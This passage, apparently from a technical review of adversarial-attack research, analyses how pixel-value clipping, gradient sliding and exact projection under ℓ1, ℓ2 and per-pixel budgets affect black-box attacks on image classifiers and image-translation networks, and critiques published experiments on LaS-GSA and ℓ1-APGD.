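The gradient g is the sum of a part along the estimate ĝ and a part perpendicular to it. In the counterexample, the part along ĝ contributes −0.24 to the change in agreement, as expected from the proof. The perpendicular part contributes +0.44, and the proof has no term for it. In a real attack, nearly all of the gradient is perpendicular to the estimate. For Inception-v3 with 50 directions, the cosine between them is 0.014, so the perpendicular part has more than 99.9% of the gradient's squared length.

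### What clipping does to each pixel

A correct version of the proposition follows from writing the change in agreement as a sum over the clipped pixels:

g·(clip(ĝ) − ĝ) = −(sum of g_i × the part of ĝ_i that clipping removes).

Clipping a pixel lowers the agreement if ĝ_i has the same sign as g_i, and raises it if the signs differ. The proposition is therefore true for the exact gradient and for any estimate with the right sign at every clipped pixel. If the estimate has the wrong sign at some clipped pixels, the proposition holds only if the total decrease from those with the right sign is larger than the total increase from the others.

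Even when clipping lowers the agreement, the attacker may have had no better step available. Suppose the step size is fixed and the attacker plans to move pixel i by p, but the pixel can move only a shorter distance r in that direction.

If the sign is right, the clipped move gains |g_i|r. This is the most the pixel can gain, because a longer move in the same direction would take it out of the feasible set.

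If the sign is wrong, the planned move would have worsened the attack's objective by |g_i||p|, but the clipped move worsens it by only |g_i|r. At a saturated pixel, r is zero, so the wrong sign has no effect.

At a fixed step size, then, the only gain that clipping removes at any pixel is gain that the limits don't allow. A step along a noisy estimate can still fall far short of the best feasible step, because some signs are wrong and some planned moves are shorter than the limits allow. This fits the small effect of limit-aware RGF in Yeh and colleagues' experiments.

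### Why so many signs are wrong

Most of the RGF estimate for pixel i comes from the slopes of other pixels, whose contributions cancel only when the attacker averages over many directions. The pixel's own slope contributes g_i/d on average, while the random part from the other pixels has a typical size of ‖g‖/(d√q). For a pixel with a typical slope of ‖g‖/√d, the ratio of the first to the second is

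√(q/d).

With 50 directions on Inception-v3, the ratio is 0.014, so the pixel's own slope hardly affects the sign of its estimate. The estimated sign is right about 55% of the time for a pixel with ten times the typical slope, and about 91% of the time for one with a hundred times the typical slope.

If the entries of the gradient and the errors are roughly normally distributed, the share of correct signs depends only on the angle θ between the estimate and the gradient:

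share of correct signs = 1 − θ/180°.

An estimate from 50 directions gets about 58% of the signs right on MNIST, 54% on CIFAR-10 and 50.4% on Inception-v3. *NATTACK* reports that NES performs differently from network to network and suggests another cause, that estimates are unstable when the network is not smooth.

Even a better use of 100 queries could not guarantee recovering all the signs for Inception-v3. In *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019) consider an idealised attacker who proposes a full list of n signs and learns exactly how many are wrong. They cite a theorem that even this attacker needs at least n/log₂(n + 1) queries to be sure of finding every sign, which is about 14,900 queries for Inception-v3's 268,203 pixels.

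A sign step can still work when many of its signs are wrong. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tested sign steps on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 1,000 random images from each dataset. Correct signs for the 30% of pixels with the largest slopes were enough to make the networks misclassify about 70% of the images. The signs in an RGF estimate are also correct slightly more often for those pixels than for the others.

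Wrong signs also make Proposition 1 fail in ordinary attacks. Suppose 2.7% of a CIFAR-10 gradient's squared length lies in saturated pixels, where the slope points outward as often as inward. Suppose also that the attacker uses 50 directions without clipping the probes. For a short step, clipping then lowers the agreement by a little over 1% on average. But the change varies between estimates, and under a normal approximation the agreement rises in about one in five of them.

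### When a noisy step goes downhill

Clipping keeps as much of each pixel's planned move as the limits allow, but it can upset the balance between pixels. Without limits, the gains from correct signs only slightly exceed the losses from wrong ones. At a saturated pixel whose slope points outward, clipping reduces a correct move to zero but leaves a wrong move unchanged, because the wrong move points inward.

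In the four-pixel example, a sign step of 0.03 gains 0.07 in total if every sign is right and loses 0.18 if every sign is wrong. If each sign is right with probability p, the average gain is 0.07p − 0.18(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 72%. Without pixel-value limits, it would be positive whenever p exceeds 50%.

This example is unfavourable because all three pixels at or near a limit have slopes that point outward. Clipping helps when a saturated pixel's slope points inward, because it removes the wrong moves and keeps the correct ones. If outward and inward slopes are equally common and equally steep, the losses and gains again nearly cancel. The saturated pixels then contribute half as much as they would without limits, and any p above 50% still gives an average gain.

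For an MNIST digit with 635 black pixels and equally steep slopes everywhere, a first sign step with 58% correct signs raises f on average if no more than about 62% of the black pixels have outward slopes, and lowers it on average beyond that. For Inception-v3, with 50.4% correct signs and one pixel in twenty saturated, the threshold is about 67% of the saturated pixels. If only one pixel in a hundred is saturated, the step raises f on average even when all the saturated pixels have outward slopes. These thresholds apply to unclipped probes and to the first step. Once pixels have moved away from their limits, they can move both ways and the errors start to cancel again.

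### A remedy from constrained optimisation

Optimisation theorists met the same difficulty long before adversarial attacks existed. An RGF estimate can be written as

ĝ = Pg,

where P is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the average of u_iu_j over the sampled directions. Mestdagh, Goussard and Orban (2020), in *Scaled Projected-Directions Methods with Application to Transmission Tomography*, recount a 1982 result by Bertsekas on steps of this kind. Even if Pg points uphill, the projected step may point downhill, however short it is. *A generalization of variable elimination for separable inverse problems beyond least squares* (2013) adds that a careless choice of P can keep an algorithm from converging. Ordinary projected gradient steps avoid the problem because their P is a multiple of the identity matrix, which preserves every sign.

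Suppose g = (2, −1) and the first pixel is at its upper limit. An attacker who samples only the direction (1, 1)/√2 gets the estimate (0.5, 0.5), which points uphill because its dot product with g is 0.5. Clipping changes the step to (0, 0.5), whose dot product with g is −0.5. The sign changes because the first pixel, which supplied all of the expected gain, cannot increase, while the second pixel still moves in the wrong direction.

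P is not diagonal, so one pixel's slope affects how another pixel moves. Averaged over all random directions, P becomes diagonal for both RGF and limit-aware RGF, so clipping the average estimate would be safe. Clipping a single estimate from a few directions isn't guaranteed to be safe.

Bertsekas solves this by setting the rows and columns of P to zero for the binding pixels, which are those at a limit with an outward slope. For RGF, this means giving these pixels a zero entry in every random direction. In the example, the only remaining direction is (0, 1). Its measured slope is −1, so the estimate is (0, −1), which points uphill and needs no clipping. Saturated pixels with inward slopes can stay in the search, because if the estimate pushes one of them outward, it has the wrong sign for that pixel and clipping removes the error.

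A black-box attacker cannot apply this solution exactly, because identifying the binding pixels requires the signs of their slopes. The attacker can instead leave out every saturated pixel. A short enough step then needs no clipping and points uphill, but saturated pixels with inward slopes stay at their limits. Under the smaller-room reading, Limit-aware RGF also leaves out all saturated pixels, and Bertsekas's result justifies this design better than Proposition 1 does.

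The attacker can also let random errors cancel before clipping. Suppose a pixel is at its maximum of 1 and its slope points outward. One noisy estimate gives a move of +0.01, and the next gives a move of -0.01. If the attacker clips after each step, the first move has no effect and the pixel ends at 0.99. If the attacker adds the moves together and clips only the result, the pixel stays at 1. This needs no extra queries, and any pixel can still move inward when enough estimates point that way. However, the sum includes old estimates, which become less accurate as the image and its gradient change.

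## How does clipping shorten a step, and can the lost length be recovered?

In the four-pixel example, the attacker planned a step of length 0.095, but clipping shortened it to 0.036. Clipping never makes a step longer, as Yeh and colleagues state in their Proposition 2. To recover the lost length, they add a procedure called gradient sliding, which moves the image further without new queries.

### Why a clipped step is never longer

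With a per-pixel budget, clipping leaves each pixel's move unchanged or makes it smaller, so the sum of the squared moves cannot increase.

The general proof uses a property of projection that the lecture chapter *Projected Gradient Descent and Frank–Wolfe* calls nonexpansiveness. If Π projects onto a convex set, then for any two images a and b

‖Π(a) − Π(b)‖ ≤ ‖a − b‖.

Let b be the current image x and let a be the planned image x + ηĝ. The current image is already feasible, so Π(x) = x, and the inequality becomes

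‖Π(x + ηĝ) − x‖ ≤ η‖ĝ‖.

The left side is the length of the projected step and the right side is the length of the planned one.

The proof by Yeh and colleagues is less complete. For a per-pixel budget, they appeal to intuition, which is enough there. For a Euclidean budget, they compare the planned step with the radius of the ball of permitted images, which works only when the current image is the original photograph, at the centre of the ball. From the edge of the ball, a projected step can cross to the other side and be almost twice the radius. Their conclusion still holds because projection is nonexpansive wherever the current image lies.

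Clipping shortens a step more when more pixels are saturated. Suppose the estimate spreads its squared length evenly over the pixels, the step is short, and the estimate is so noisy that it pushes half of the saturated pixels past their limits. CIFAR-10 photographs have at most 2.7% of their pixels saturated on average, so the first step loses at most 0.7% of its length. In an MNIST digit, at least 81% of the pixels are black, so the first step loses at least 23%. Late in an attack, when most pixels may have reached their maximum allowed change in either direction, a new random step loses about 29%.

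### Gradient sliding

In gradient sliding, the attacker subtracts the clipped step's length from the planned length l = η‖ĝ‖, moves the remaining distance in the same direction, and clips again. If clipping shortens this movement too, the attacker subtracts its length from the remaining distance and repeats, up to a fixed number of slides. These calculations run on the attacker's own computer and require no queries to the target model.

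In the four-pixel example, the clipped step is (0, 0.03, 0.02, 0), which leaves 0.059 of the planned length unused. Pixel 3 has reached its limit, so the first slide moves only pixel 2, by 0.049. A second slide moves pixel 2 by the remaining 0.010. Together, the two slides raise the expected gain from 0.07 to 0.129, close to the 0.133 that the best feasible step of the planned length would achieve.

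| Method | Move of pixel 2 | Move of pixel 3 | Distance from start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping only | 0.030 | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.070 |
| One slide | 0.079 | 0.020 | 0.081 | 0.119 |
| Two slides | 0.089 | 0.020 | 0.091 | 0.129 |
| Step size 0.093 instead of 0.03, then clipping | 0.093 | 0.020 | 0.095 | 0.133 |

Stretching the clipped step to the planned length and clipping it again is simpler than the first slide and gives the same image. The last row shows a better result than either.

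### Sliding is a larger step size

With a per-pixel budget, sliding always ends at an image that the attacker could have reached with a larger step size and a single clipping. After the first clipping, each pixel either is at a limit or has moved by exactly ηĝ_i. A slide multiplies all these moves by the same factor. The pixels at a limit stay there, and the others end up where a larger η would have put them. The same holds for every later slide. In the example, two slides give the same image as a step size of 0.089.

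Searching among these images is a long-established technique in optimisation. The NEOS Guide's *Gradient Projection Methods* describes an algorithm that follows the path Π(x − α∇f(x)) for increasing α until it finds a suitable step size. The minus sign is there because the algorithm minimises f. The path bends each time another pixel reaches its limit and is straight in between. Sliding goes further along this path, but the length of the planned step determines where it stops.

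Sliding stops a little early because it adds up the lengths of its separate movements, and a bent route is longer than the straight line between its ends. An attacker who wants a clipped step of length 0.095 can instead find the step size η by bisection, without sending a query, because the clipped step never gets shorter as η grows. The resulting step has the largest dot product with the estimated gradient among all feasible steps of at most that length, by the argument given earlier for the exact gradient. Sliding can therefore match this dot product but never exceed it.

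A larger learning rate for the whole attack is a cruder substitute because it also lengthens steps that clipping did not shorten. The attacker could instead try several points on the path and keep the one with the highest score. Each trial takes only one query, compared with 100 for a gradient estimate from 50 directions.

### When the lost length was not worth having

A longer step gains more only while f is close to linear. The clipped step along the exact gradient also maximises

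g·D − ‖D‖²/(2η)

over all feasible steps D, because this is the same problem as finding the feasible step nearest to ηg. The second term acts as a penalty for curvature. If f really does curve downward at the rate 1/η in every direction, the expression gives the true change in f, and the clipped step is already the best one available.

With η = 0.03 in the four-pixel example, the clipped step would raise f by 0.048, but after two slides f would be 0.009 lower than at the start. Sliding therefore helps if the learning rate was too small for the pixels that can still move, and hurts if the rate was already right. The standard theory doesn't require restoring the lost length. *Projected Gradient Descent and Frank–Wolfe* presents proofs that projected gradient descent converges at the same rates as gradient descent without limits, although these guarantees don't carry over to the non-convex scores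 of a neural network.

Sliding also repeats the estimate's mistakes. In the earlier example with g = (2, −1) and an estimate of (0.5, 0.5), clipping stopped the first pixel and left the step (0, 0.5), which lowers f by 0.5. If the second pixel has enough room, sliding extends that pixel's move to 0.71, and f falls by 0.71 instead. Sliding resembles momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next one, but it reuses a single estimate and so lacks momentum's advantage of combining several estimates whose errors partly cancel.

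Work on attacks with exact gradients suggests that clipping may weaken an attack only slightly overall. *Constrained Gradient Descent*, which calls clipping "an ad hoc operation", proposes an attack that can exceed the perturbation budget during the search but is penalized when it does. With the same per-pixel budget, this attack found on average 0.3–1.3% more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD, a strong attack that clips.

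### The printed formula and the algorithm

The procedure described above is a corrected version of what Yeh and colleagues printed. Their formula for a slide is

s_i = Π(s_{i−1} + l_i (s_{i−1} − s_{i−2})),

where s_{i−1} and s_{i−2} are the last two images and l_i is the remaining length. The difference s_{i−1} − s_{i−2} already has a length of its own, and the formula doesn't divide by it. In the four-pixel example, the first slide would then cover 0.0021 instead of 0.059 before clipping, and two slides would raise the gain only from 0.070 to 0.072. (The sum that defines l_i also includes the movement to s_i, which the attacker has not yet made.)

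The missing division may have mattered much less in the experiments. In their description of projected gradient descent, Yeh and colleagues scale the gradient to length 1, and their learning rate is also 1. If clipping shortens such a step to 0.9, the formula gives a slide of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, close to the intended 0.1.

The algorithm listing has more serious errors. It reverses the sign of the difference, so the slide goes back towards the starting image. It also does not count the clipped step as distance already covered, so the first slide can use the whole planned length. With a planned length of 1, these two errors together would return the image exactly to where the step began. If clipping had removed little, a second slide would then recover only a small part of the step. The reported improvement is unlikely to have come from this procedure.

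If the program has the right sign but counts distance as the listing does, a step of length 1 that needed no clipping would slide forward by another 1, so "sliding" would double the learning rate for most of the attack. The signs in the listing are poor evidence either way, because the listing also steps towards a larger distance between the output and the original photograph, which is the opposite of the goal. Yeh and colleagues have released their code, and the only way to find out which rule they ran is to read it. Its introductory page mentions "3 optimization tricks" without giving their formulas.

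### The portrait experiment

Yeh and colleagues tested how well their full method, LaS-GSA, protects photographs from three CycleGAN image-translation networks. One turns black hair blond, one adds glasses to a face, and one turns blue shirts red. They trained the first two on celebrity portraits and the third on photographs from Google Image Search. They tested each network on 100 photographs, with a per-pixel budget of 0.1, a probe radius of 0.001 and a limit of 100,000 queries per photograph.

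Their success score compares the output with what the network would have produced without the attack:

score = 100 × [1 − ‖T(x′) − x‖² / ‖T(x) − x‖²].

A score of 100 means the network returns the original photograph x exactly, and 0 means the attack has brought the output no closer to x. An attack succeeds if the score exceeds 75, which requires the Euclidean distance to fall below half its usual value. Fifty people helped set this threshold by judging 100 samples.

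The four rival methods were Bandit, Square, plain RGF and Prior-RGF. Prior-RGF takes a suggested direction from a substitute network with the same architecture as the target, which Yeh and colleagues trained on 100 similar photographs. The table gives the success rate and the average number of queries, but omits the average where every attack failed.

| Method | Success, hair | Success, glasses | Success, shirt | Queries, hair | Queries, glasses | Queries, shirt |
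|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 0% | 10% | 0% | – | 90,019 | – |
| Square | 23% | 40% | 25% | 87,196 | 60,194 | 80,778 |
| RGF | 71% | 88% | 23% | 53,237 | 58,049 | 85,969 |
| Prior-RGF | 69% | 78% | 23% | 51,330 | 81,580 | 80,463 |
| LaS-GSA | 85% | 95% | 40% | 42,917 | 40,298 | 79,934 |

LaS-GSA has the highest success rate and the lowest average query count on all three networks. Its success rate is only 7 percentage points higher than RGF's on the glasses network, and it uses only 7% fewer queries than RGF on the shirt network, so the claim that it beats RGF by at least 10% on both measures is overstated.

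The query averages evidently count each failure as 100,000 queries. Bandit failed on 90 of the 100 photographs in the glasses test, which accounts for 90,000 of its average of 90,019. On the hair-colour network, without the failures, RGF averages about 34,100 queries per success and LaS-GSA about 32,800. Most of LaS-GSA's 19% reduction in queries in the table therefore comes from fewer failures. Comparing only successes is somewhat unfair to LaS-GSA, because the extra photographs it solved were probably difficult.

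Progress also slows greatly during an attack. In one hair-colour example, LaS-GSA reached a score of 40 after 1,056 queries, 67 after 10,551 and 75 after 31,651. Its score was 94 when the attack stopped at the limit.

### What each component added

LaS-GSA combines sliding with limit-aware RGF, which adjusts the random directions to how far each pixel can still move, and with a "self-guiding prior", a suggested direction that needs no substitute network. The prior starts from the difference a = T(x′) − x between the current output and the original. The exact gradient of the squared distance is 2Jᵀa, where J is the matrix that describes how each output pixel responds to each input pixel. The attacker cannot compute Jᵀa with few queries, but can estimate Ja by moving the image slightly along a and observing how the output changes. If each input pixel mainly affects the output pixel in the same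 place, J is nearly diagonal, and Ja and Jᵀa point in similar directions. On the hair-colour network, the prior's cosine similarity with the true gradient was more than three times that of the substitute network's prior. The method requires the whole output image, so it would not work with only a classifier's scores.

The ablation, in which Yeh and colleagues remove components to see what each one adds, covers only the hair-colour network.

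| Self-guiding prior | Limit-aware RGF | Sliding | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 71% | 53,237 |
| No | No | Yes | 76% | 48,849 |
| Yes | No | No | 81% | 49,743 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 84% | 43,694 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 80% | 51,871 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 85% | 42,917 |

The prior adds the most, raising the success rate by 10 points without sliding and by 8 with it. Sliding adds 3 to 5 points and reduces queries by 8% to 17%. Limit-aware RGF changes the success rate by one point in each case, using 4% more queries without sliding and 2% fewer with it. So the two components designed for the pixel limits, sliding and limit-aware RGF, account for only a small part of the improvement, and nearly all of that part comes from sliding.

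With 100 photographs, one percentage point is one photograph, so the effect of limit-aware RGF is indistinguishable from zero. The gains from sliding could also be due to chance. Even in the most favourable case for a gain of five, where sliding gained five photographs and lost none, chance alone would produce so one-sided a result one time in 32. All three comparisons and the query averages favour sliding, but they use the same photographs and are not independent. The 14-point difference between RGF and the full method is much less likely to be due to chance. It is roughly 2.4 times its standard error if the two sets of results are treated as independent.

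The ablation also does not compare different learning rates. Since sliding acts like a larger step size whenever clipping shortens a step, plain RGF with a learning rate above 1 might have gained just as much. The planned steps may well have been short. Yeh and colleagues give the number of output pixels as about a million, and a step of length 1 spread evenly over a million pixels moves each by 0.001. A pixel that starts well inside [0,1] would need 100 such moves in the same direction to use up its budget of 0.1. Early in the attack, clipping would then affect only pixels that started almost black or white, so correct sliding would have little length to restore.

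### A later test by another group

No one appears to have independently tested gradient sliding on its own. In *Practical Disruption of Image Translation Deepfake Networks*, Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2023) ran the full LaS-GSA method against GANimation, a network that changes facial expressions. They tried to cancel three expression changes, each on 1,000 photographs, with at most 10,000 queries per attack. SimBA, one of the methods in the table, changes one pixel at a time and keeps the changes that help.

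| Method | Success | Average queries | Average Euclidean size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 98.8% | 598 | 1.82 |
| Bandit | 96.3% | 855 | 4.38 |
| SimBA | 97.9% | 551 | 4.87 |
| Square | 98.8% | 531 | 5.00 |
| LaS-GSA | 82.1% | 3,767 | 1.65 |

LaS-GSA succeeded least often and used more than four times as many queries as any other method in the table. Bandit, which had failed on every hair-colour photograph, succeeded in 96.3% of the attacks here. Rankings of these methods therefore don't carry over from one experiment to another. This doesn't prove that the earlier Bandit test used poor settings, because the networks and success thresholds also differ.

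The comparison is weak evidence about sliding, because Ruiz and colleagues removed LaS-GSA's perturbation budget. Their other attacks used Euclidean distance, so they set the per-pixel budget to infinity and left only the limits at 0 and 1. Few pixels would then need clipping, apart from those nearly black or white in the photograph, so sliding would have almost nothing to recover. If limit-aware RGF uses half of each pixel's interval, it also becomes plain RGF, because every interval has the same length. LaS-GSA made the smallest changes of all the methods even without a budget, which suggests that a higher learning rate might have helped it.

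Ruiz and colleagues also object that the original experiment used tens of thousands of queries per photograph. A website could detect so many queries and slow or block them, and an attack on 100 photographs could take days. Their method first attacks a small set of photographs, extracts the patterns that the successful changes have in common, and tries those patterns on new photographs. It succeeded on 98.8% of the expression attacks with an average of 231 queries. That average excludes the preliminary attacks, which took 352 queries per photograph on 100 photographs for each expression.

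## How does the measure of perturbation size change the effect of the pixel limits?

With a per-pixel budget (the ℓ∞ norm), each pixel has its own interval of allowed values, and clipping to these intervals is the exact projection. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) also proves this. If a pixel reaches its value limit before using its full budget, other pixels can't use the remainder.

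A budget can also limit the total change to the image, measured by its Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm) or the sum of the absolute changes (the ℓ1 norm). All pixels then share one budget, and an attacker who clips pixel values carelessly can leave part of it unused.

### Euclidean budgets

Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (0.9, 0.5), with a Euclidean budget of ε = 0.5 and a slope of 1 at both pixels. Without pixel limits, the best change would be (0.354, 0.354), which has length 0.5. The first pixel can rise by only 0.1, so clipping reduces the change to (0.1, 0.354), which has length 0.37. About a quarter of the permitted length goes unused.

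The best feasible change is (0.1, 0.490). The first pixel moves to its limit, and the second moves as far as the L2 budget of 0.5 then allows, since 0.1² + 0.490² = 0.5². The first-order gain rises from 0.454 to 0.590.

The waste comes from scaling the change to the budget before clipping it. Planning a longer move, such as (1, 1), doesn't help, because scaling shrinks it to (0.354, 0.354) again. If the attacker clips first, the planned move becomes (0.1, 0.5), and scaling then gives (0.098, 0.490), which is almost the best change. Liang and colleagues prove that both orders always produce a feasible image but that neither is exact in general. They found clipping first much more accurate, and AutoAttack, a widely used collection of attacks, clips first.

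Clipping first can also go wrong. Suppose both pixels are at 0.5, the budget is 0.3, and the attacker plans a move of (4, 1) along the gradient. Clipping reduces the move to (0.5, 0.5), and scaling then reduces it to (0.212, 0.212), so both pixels change equally even though the first slope is four times as steep as the second. Scaling first gives the exact answer, (0.291, 0.073), and a gain of 1.24 instead of 1.06.

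The exact projection requires a search for a single number. Let w be the planned change from the original image and δ the feasible change nearest to it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, put a price λ on squared length and minimise

(δ_i − w_i)² + λδ_i²

for each pixel separately. Without pixel limits, the minimum lies at w_i/(1 + λ). The expression is a parabola in δ_i, so with limits the best choice is the permitted value nearest to that point:

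δ_i = clip(w_i / (1 + λ)).

All pixels share the same λ. If the clipped plan already meets the budget, λ is zero. Otherwise, the length of δ falls as λ grows, and the attacker can find the right value without any queries by bisection between 0 and ‖w‖/ε − 1. At the upper end, w/(1 + λ) has length exactly ε, so the formula gives the same result as scaling first and clipping second. For the plan (1, 1) in the first example, the upper end is 1.83 and the right value is 1.04.

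Exact projection does not lengthen a planned change that is too short. If the attacker plans (0.354, 0.354), the nearest feasible change is still (0.1, 0.354). To use the whole budget, the attacker has to multiply the planned change by a factor that gives it the right length after clipping. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, compute this factor directly, without a binary search, for any p-norm. Gradient sliding has a similar purpose for single steps. An algorithm in *Path Finding I* (2013), a work on linear programming, finds the best change by first ignoring the limits. It then sets the entry that exceeds its limit by the largest factor to that limit, and repeats the calculation for the other entries with the remaining budget.

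How much of the budget the simple method leaves unused depends on the picture. The earlier estimate that clipping removes about 23% of a step's length on an MNIST digit also applies here if all slopes are equally steep and the pixels away from their limits have enough room to change. Using the whole budget would then increase the gain by 30%.

### Sum budgets and the steepest step

A sum budget requires |δ_1| + … + |δ_d| ≤ ε. Without pixel limits, the attacker should use the whole budget on the pixel with the steepest slope, because every unit of change uses the same amount of the budget and changing that pixel has the largest effect. But in *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) use ε = 12 for CIFAR-10, where no pixel can change by more than 1, so one pixel cannot use the whole budget. They point out that the limits matter more under this budget than under the usual budgets for the other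 norms, 0.5 for Euclidean length and 8/255 per pixel.

With the limits, the attacker finds the best change by sorting the pixels by the size of their slopes. The attacker moves the steepest pixel uphill to its limit, then the next, and continues until the budget runs out, which may leave the last pixel short of its limit.

For example, suppose x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.5), the slopes are (1, 0.4, 0.3) and ε = 0.6. The single-pixel change is (0.6, 0, 0), which clipping reduces to (0.1, 0, 0), a sixth of the budget. The ranking gives (0.1, 0.5, 0), which uses the whole budget and gains 0.30 instead of 0.10.

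Croce and Hein also calculate how many pixels this best change alters on average if pixel values are spread evenly over [0,1]. For ε = 12 the average is 24.67. They prove a lower bound of only 18.5, but report that the average exceeds 2ε over a reasonable range of budgets. A short calculation explains why. A pixel can move uphill by ½ on average, so spending ε takes about 2ε pixels. The last pixel has on average a third of a unit of unused room, which adds two thirds of a pixel to the count. The average is therefore very close to 2ε + 2/3 once ε exceeds 1.

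Real images may not follow this rule. If slopes point up and down equally often, about 40% of the pixels in an MNIST digit would be black and have a downward slope. The attacker would skip these and change about 15 pixels with a budget of 12.

### Exact and two-stage projection

The exact projection onto a sum budget and the pixel limits also depends on one number, λ. The penalty now applies to |δ_i| instead of δ_i², so the attacker reduces the magnitude of every planned change by λ, sets changes smaller than λ to zero, and clips the rest to the pixel limits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues derived this form in 2019 and found λ by bisection. Croce and Hein, who learned of that work after their own paper was accepted, give an algorithm that finds λ exactly.

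As λ rises, the total change falls in straight segments with at most 2d bends. Each pixel can add one bend where it comes off its limit and another where its change reaches zero. The algorithm sorts the bends, checks them in order until the total drops below ε, and solves a linear equation on the last segment. Sorting takes most of the running time, which is of order d log d, the same as for a sum budget without pixel limits. In the paper's tests, 100 iterations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images took 27 seconds with its attack and 25 seconds with SLIDE, an earlier attack with a simpler projection.

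SLIDE projects in two stages, first meeting the sum budget while ignoring the pixel limits, and then clipping to [0,1]. The table shows the results of several methods on the three-pixel example, with the gradient (1, 0.4, 0.3) itself as the planned change.

| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Budget used | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget first, then limits | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
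| Limits first, then budget | 0.033 | 0.333 | 0.233 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Exact projection | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.6 | 0.28 |
| Best feasible change | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

In the first row, the budget stage allots a change of 0.6 to pixel 1 and removes the changes to the other two. Clipping then reduces the change to pixel 1 by 0.5 but does not redistribute that amount to the other pixels. The exact projection uses λ = 0.1, whereas the budget stage used 0.4.

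Croce and Hein prove in a lemma that the two-stage result is never farther from the original image than the exact projection, when distance is the sum of absolute changes. It is strictly closer whenever the budget stage leaves a pixel outside [0,1] and the exact projection uses the full budget. They conclude that the two-stage method keeps the attack from exploring part of the feasible set.

The two-stage method leaves every feasible image unchanged, so an attack could still reach any of them by producing it exactly. In practice, attacks produce images outside the feasible set and rely on projection to bring them back to its edge. In a simulation with random images and steps that changed fewer than 50 pixels, the exact projection stayed at the edge of the budget, while the two-stage result landed far inside. SLIDE's steps on CIFAR-10 are within this range, at about 31 pixels each.

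### Results with full access

Croce and Hein built an attack called ℓ1-APGD around the exact projection. It computes exact gradients, so it needs full access to the network. Each step moves the pixels with the steepest slopes by equal amounts. The attack starts by moving 20% of all pixels and later moves two thirds as many as were changed in the best image so far, adapting its step size as it runs. In its strongest form, it runs 30% of its iterations with a budget of 3ε, then 30% with 2ε, and the rest with ε.

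The table gives the percentage of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that four of the twelve networks still classified correctly after an attack with ε = 12, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. SLIDE and ℓ1-APGD had full access to the networks and 100 iterations. The other three attacks are black-box methods, with 5,000 queries per image for ZO-ADMM and Square.

| Network | No attack | SLIDE | ℓ1-APGD | ZO-ADMM | Pointwise | ℓ1 Square |
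|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against ℓ1-APGD | 87.1 | 66.6 | 61.3 | 86.3 | 79.7 | 71.8 |
| Trained against Euclidean attacks | 89.1 | 32.3 | 27.1 | 85.9 | 70.5 | 50.3 |
| Trained against per-pixel attacks | 88.7 | 14.2 | 8.0 | 69.3 | 57.6 | 28.0 |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 79.4 | 33.3 | 41.4 | 78.5 | 36.2 | 20.2 |

ℓ1-APGD beat SLIDE on eleven of the twelve networks, by between 1.4 and 11.7 percentage points. This gap does not measure the value of exact projection alone, since the attacks also differ in step size, number of pixels per step and use of larger budgets. When Croce and Hein changed only the projection, nearly every attack improved. The improvement was slight for SLIDE and larger for ℓ1-APGD.

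Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, found a much larger effect in a related test. They added a cap of 16/255 per pixel to a sum budget of 4 and attacked 4,750 CIFAR-10 images. ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 47% of the images when it ran without the cap and only its finished images were clipped, and on 92% when it projected exactly onto all the constraints at every step. For FMN, an attack that searches for the smallest successful change, the rates were 4% and 92%. These figures overstate how much two-stage projection weakens an attack, because a cap of 16/255 removes far more than the pixel limits do, and an attack that clips at every step can partly compensate later.

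The same experiments suggest that ℓ1 attacks do not depend on very large changes to a few pixels. In all 18 combinations of attack and ordinarily trained network, a cap of 32/255 or tighter preserved at least 95% of the original success rate. The exceptions were among adversarially trained networks. On two that were trained against per-pixel attacks, ℓ1-APGD kept less than 95% of its original success rate at every cap tested. On ordinary networks, a poor method of enforcing the limits therefore probably reduces an ℓ1 attack's success more than the limits themselves do.

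### The ℓ1 Square Attack

The original Square Attack, a random search, scales each candidate change to the budget and clips it to the pixel limits. Croce and Hein say that this performs poorly when the budget limits the sum of the pixel changes, though they give no figures. Their version triples the candidate's total change from the original image and then applies the exact projection. The projection reduces every pixel's change by the same amount, which removes the small changes and leaves the budget concentrated on fewer pixels.

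This attack beat both rival black-box attacks on all twelve networks. The comparison somewhat favours it, because Pointwise comes from work on changing as few pixels as possible, and ZO-ADMM is designed to minimise the sum of changes instead of working within a fixed budget. ZO-ADMM usually found an adversarial image but could not bring the total change below 12 within 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein also had to adapt it from a Euclidean version, because no code for the sum norm was available.

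Full access to the network still made attacks much more effective in most cases. On the network trained against Euclidean attacks, the full-access attack ℓ1-APGD left 27.1% of images correctly classified, compared with 50.3% for the black-box attack Square. Square was more effective where the defence obscured the gradients, leaving 20.2% correctly classified compared with 41.4% for ℓ1-APGD.

### What carries over to an estimated gradient?

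The exact projection works unchanged in a black-box attack, since it uses only the original image, the planned image and the constraints, all of which the attacker knows. The ranking of pixels is more sensitive to errors in the estimated gradient, because it depends on the size of each individual slope.

This example uses a CIFAR-10 attack with a sum budget and 50 random directions per estimate, and assumes that slopes and errors are roughly normally distributed. The attacker picks the 25 pixels with the largest estimated slopes. On average, only 0.3 of them are among the 25 with the largest true slopes. The estimated slope has the right sign for about 65% of the picked pixels, compared with 54% over the whole image. The step gains about 13% of what it would gain with the exact ranking. This share equals the cosine between the estimate and the gradient. It is the same for a Euclidean or per-pixel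 budget, so on average noise does not reduce the share more under the sum budget.

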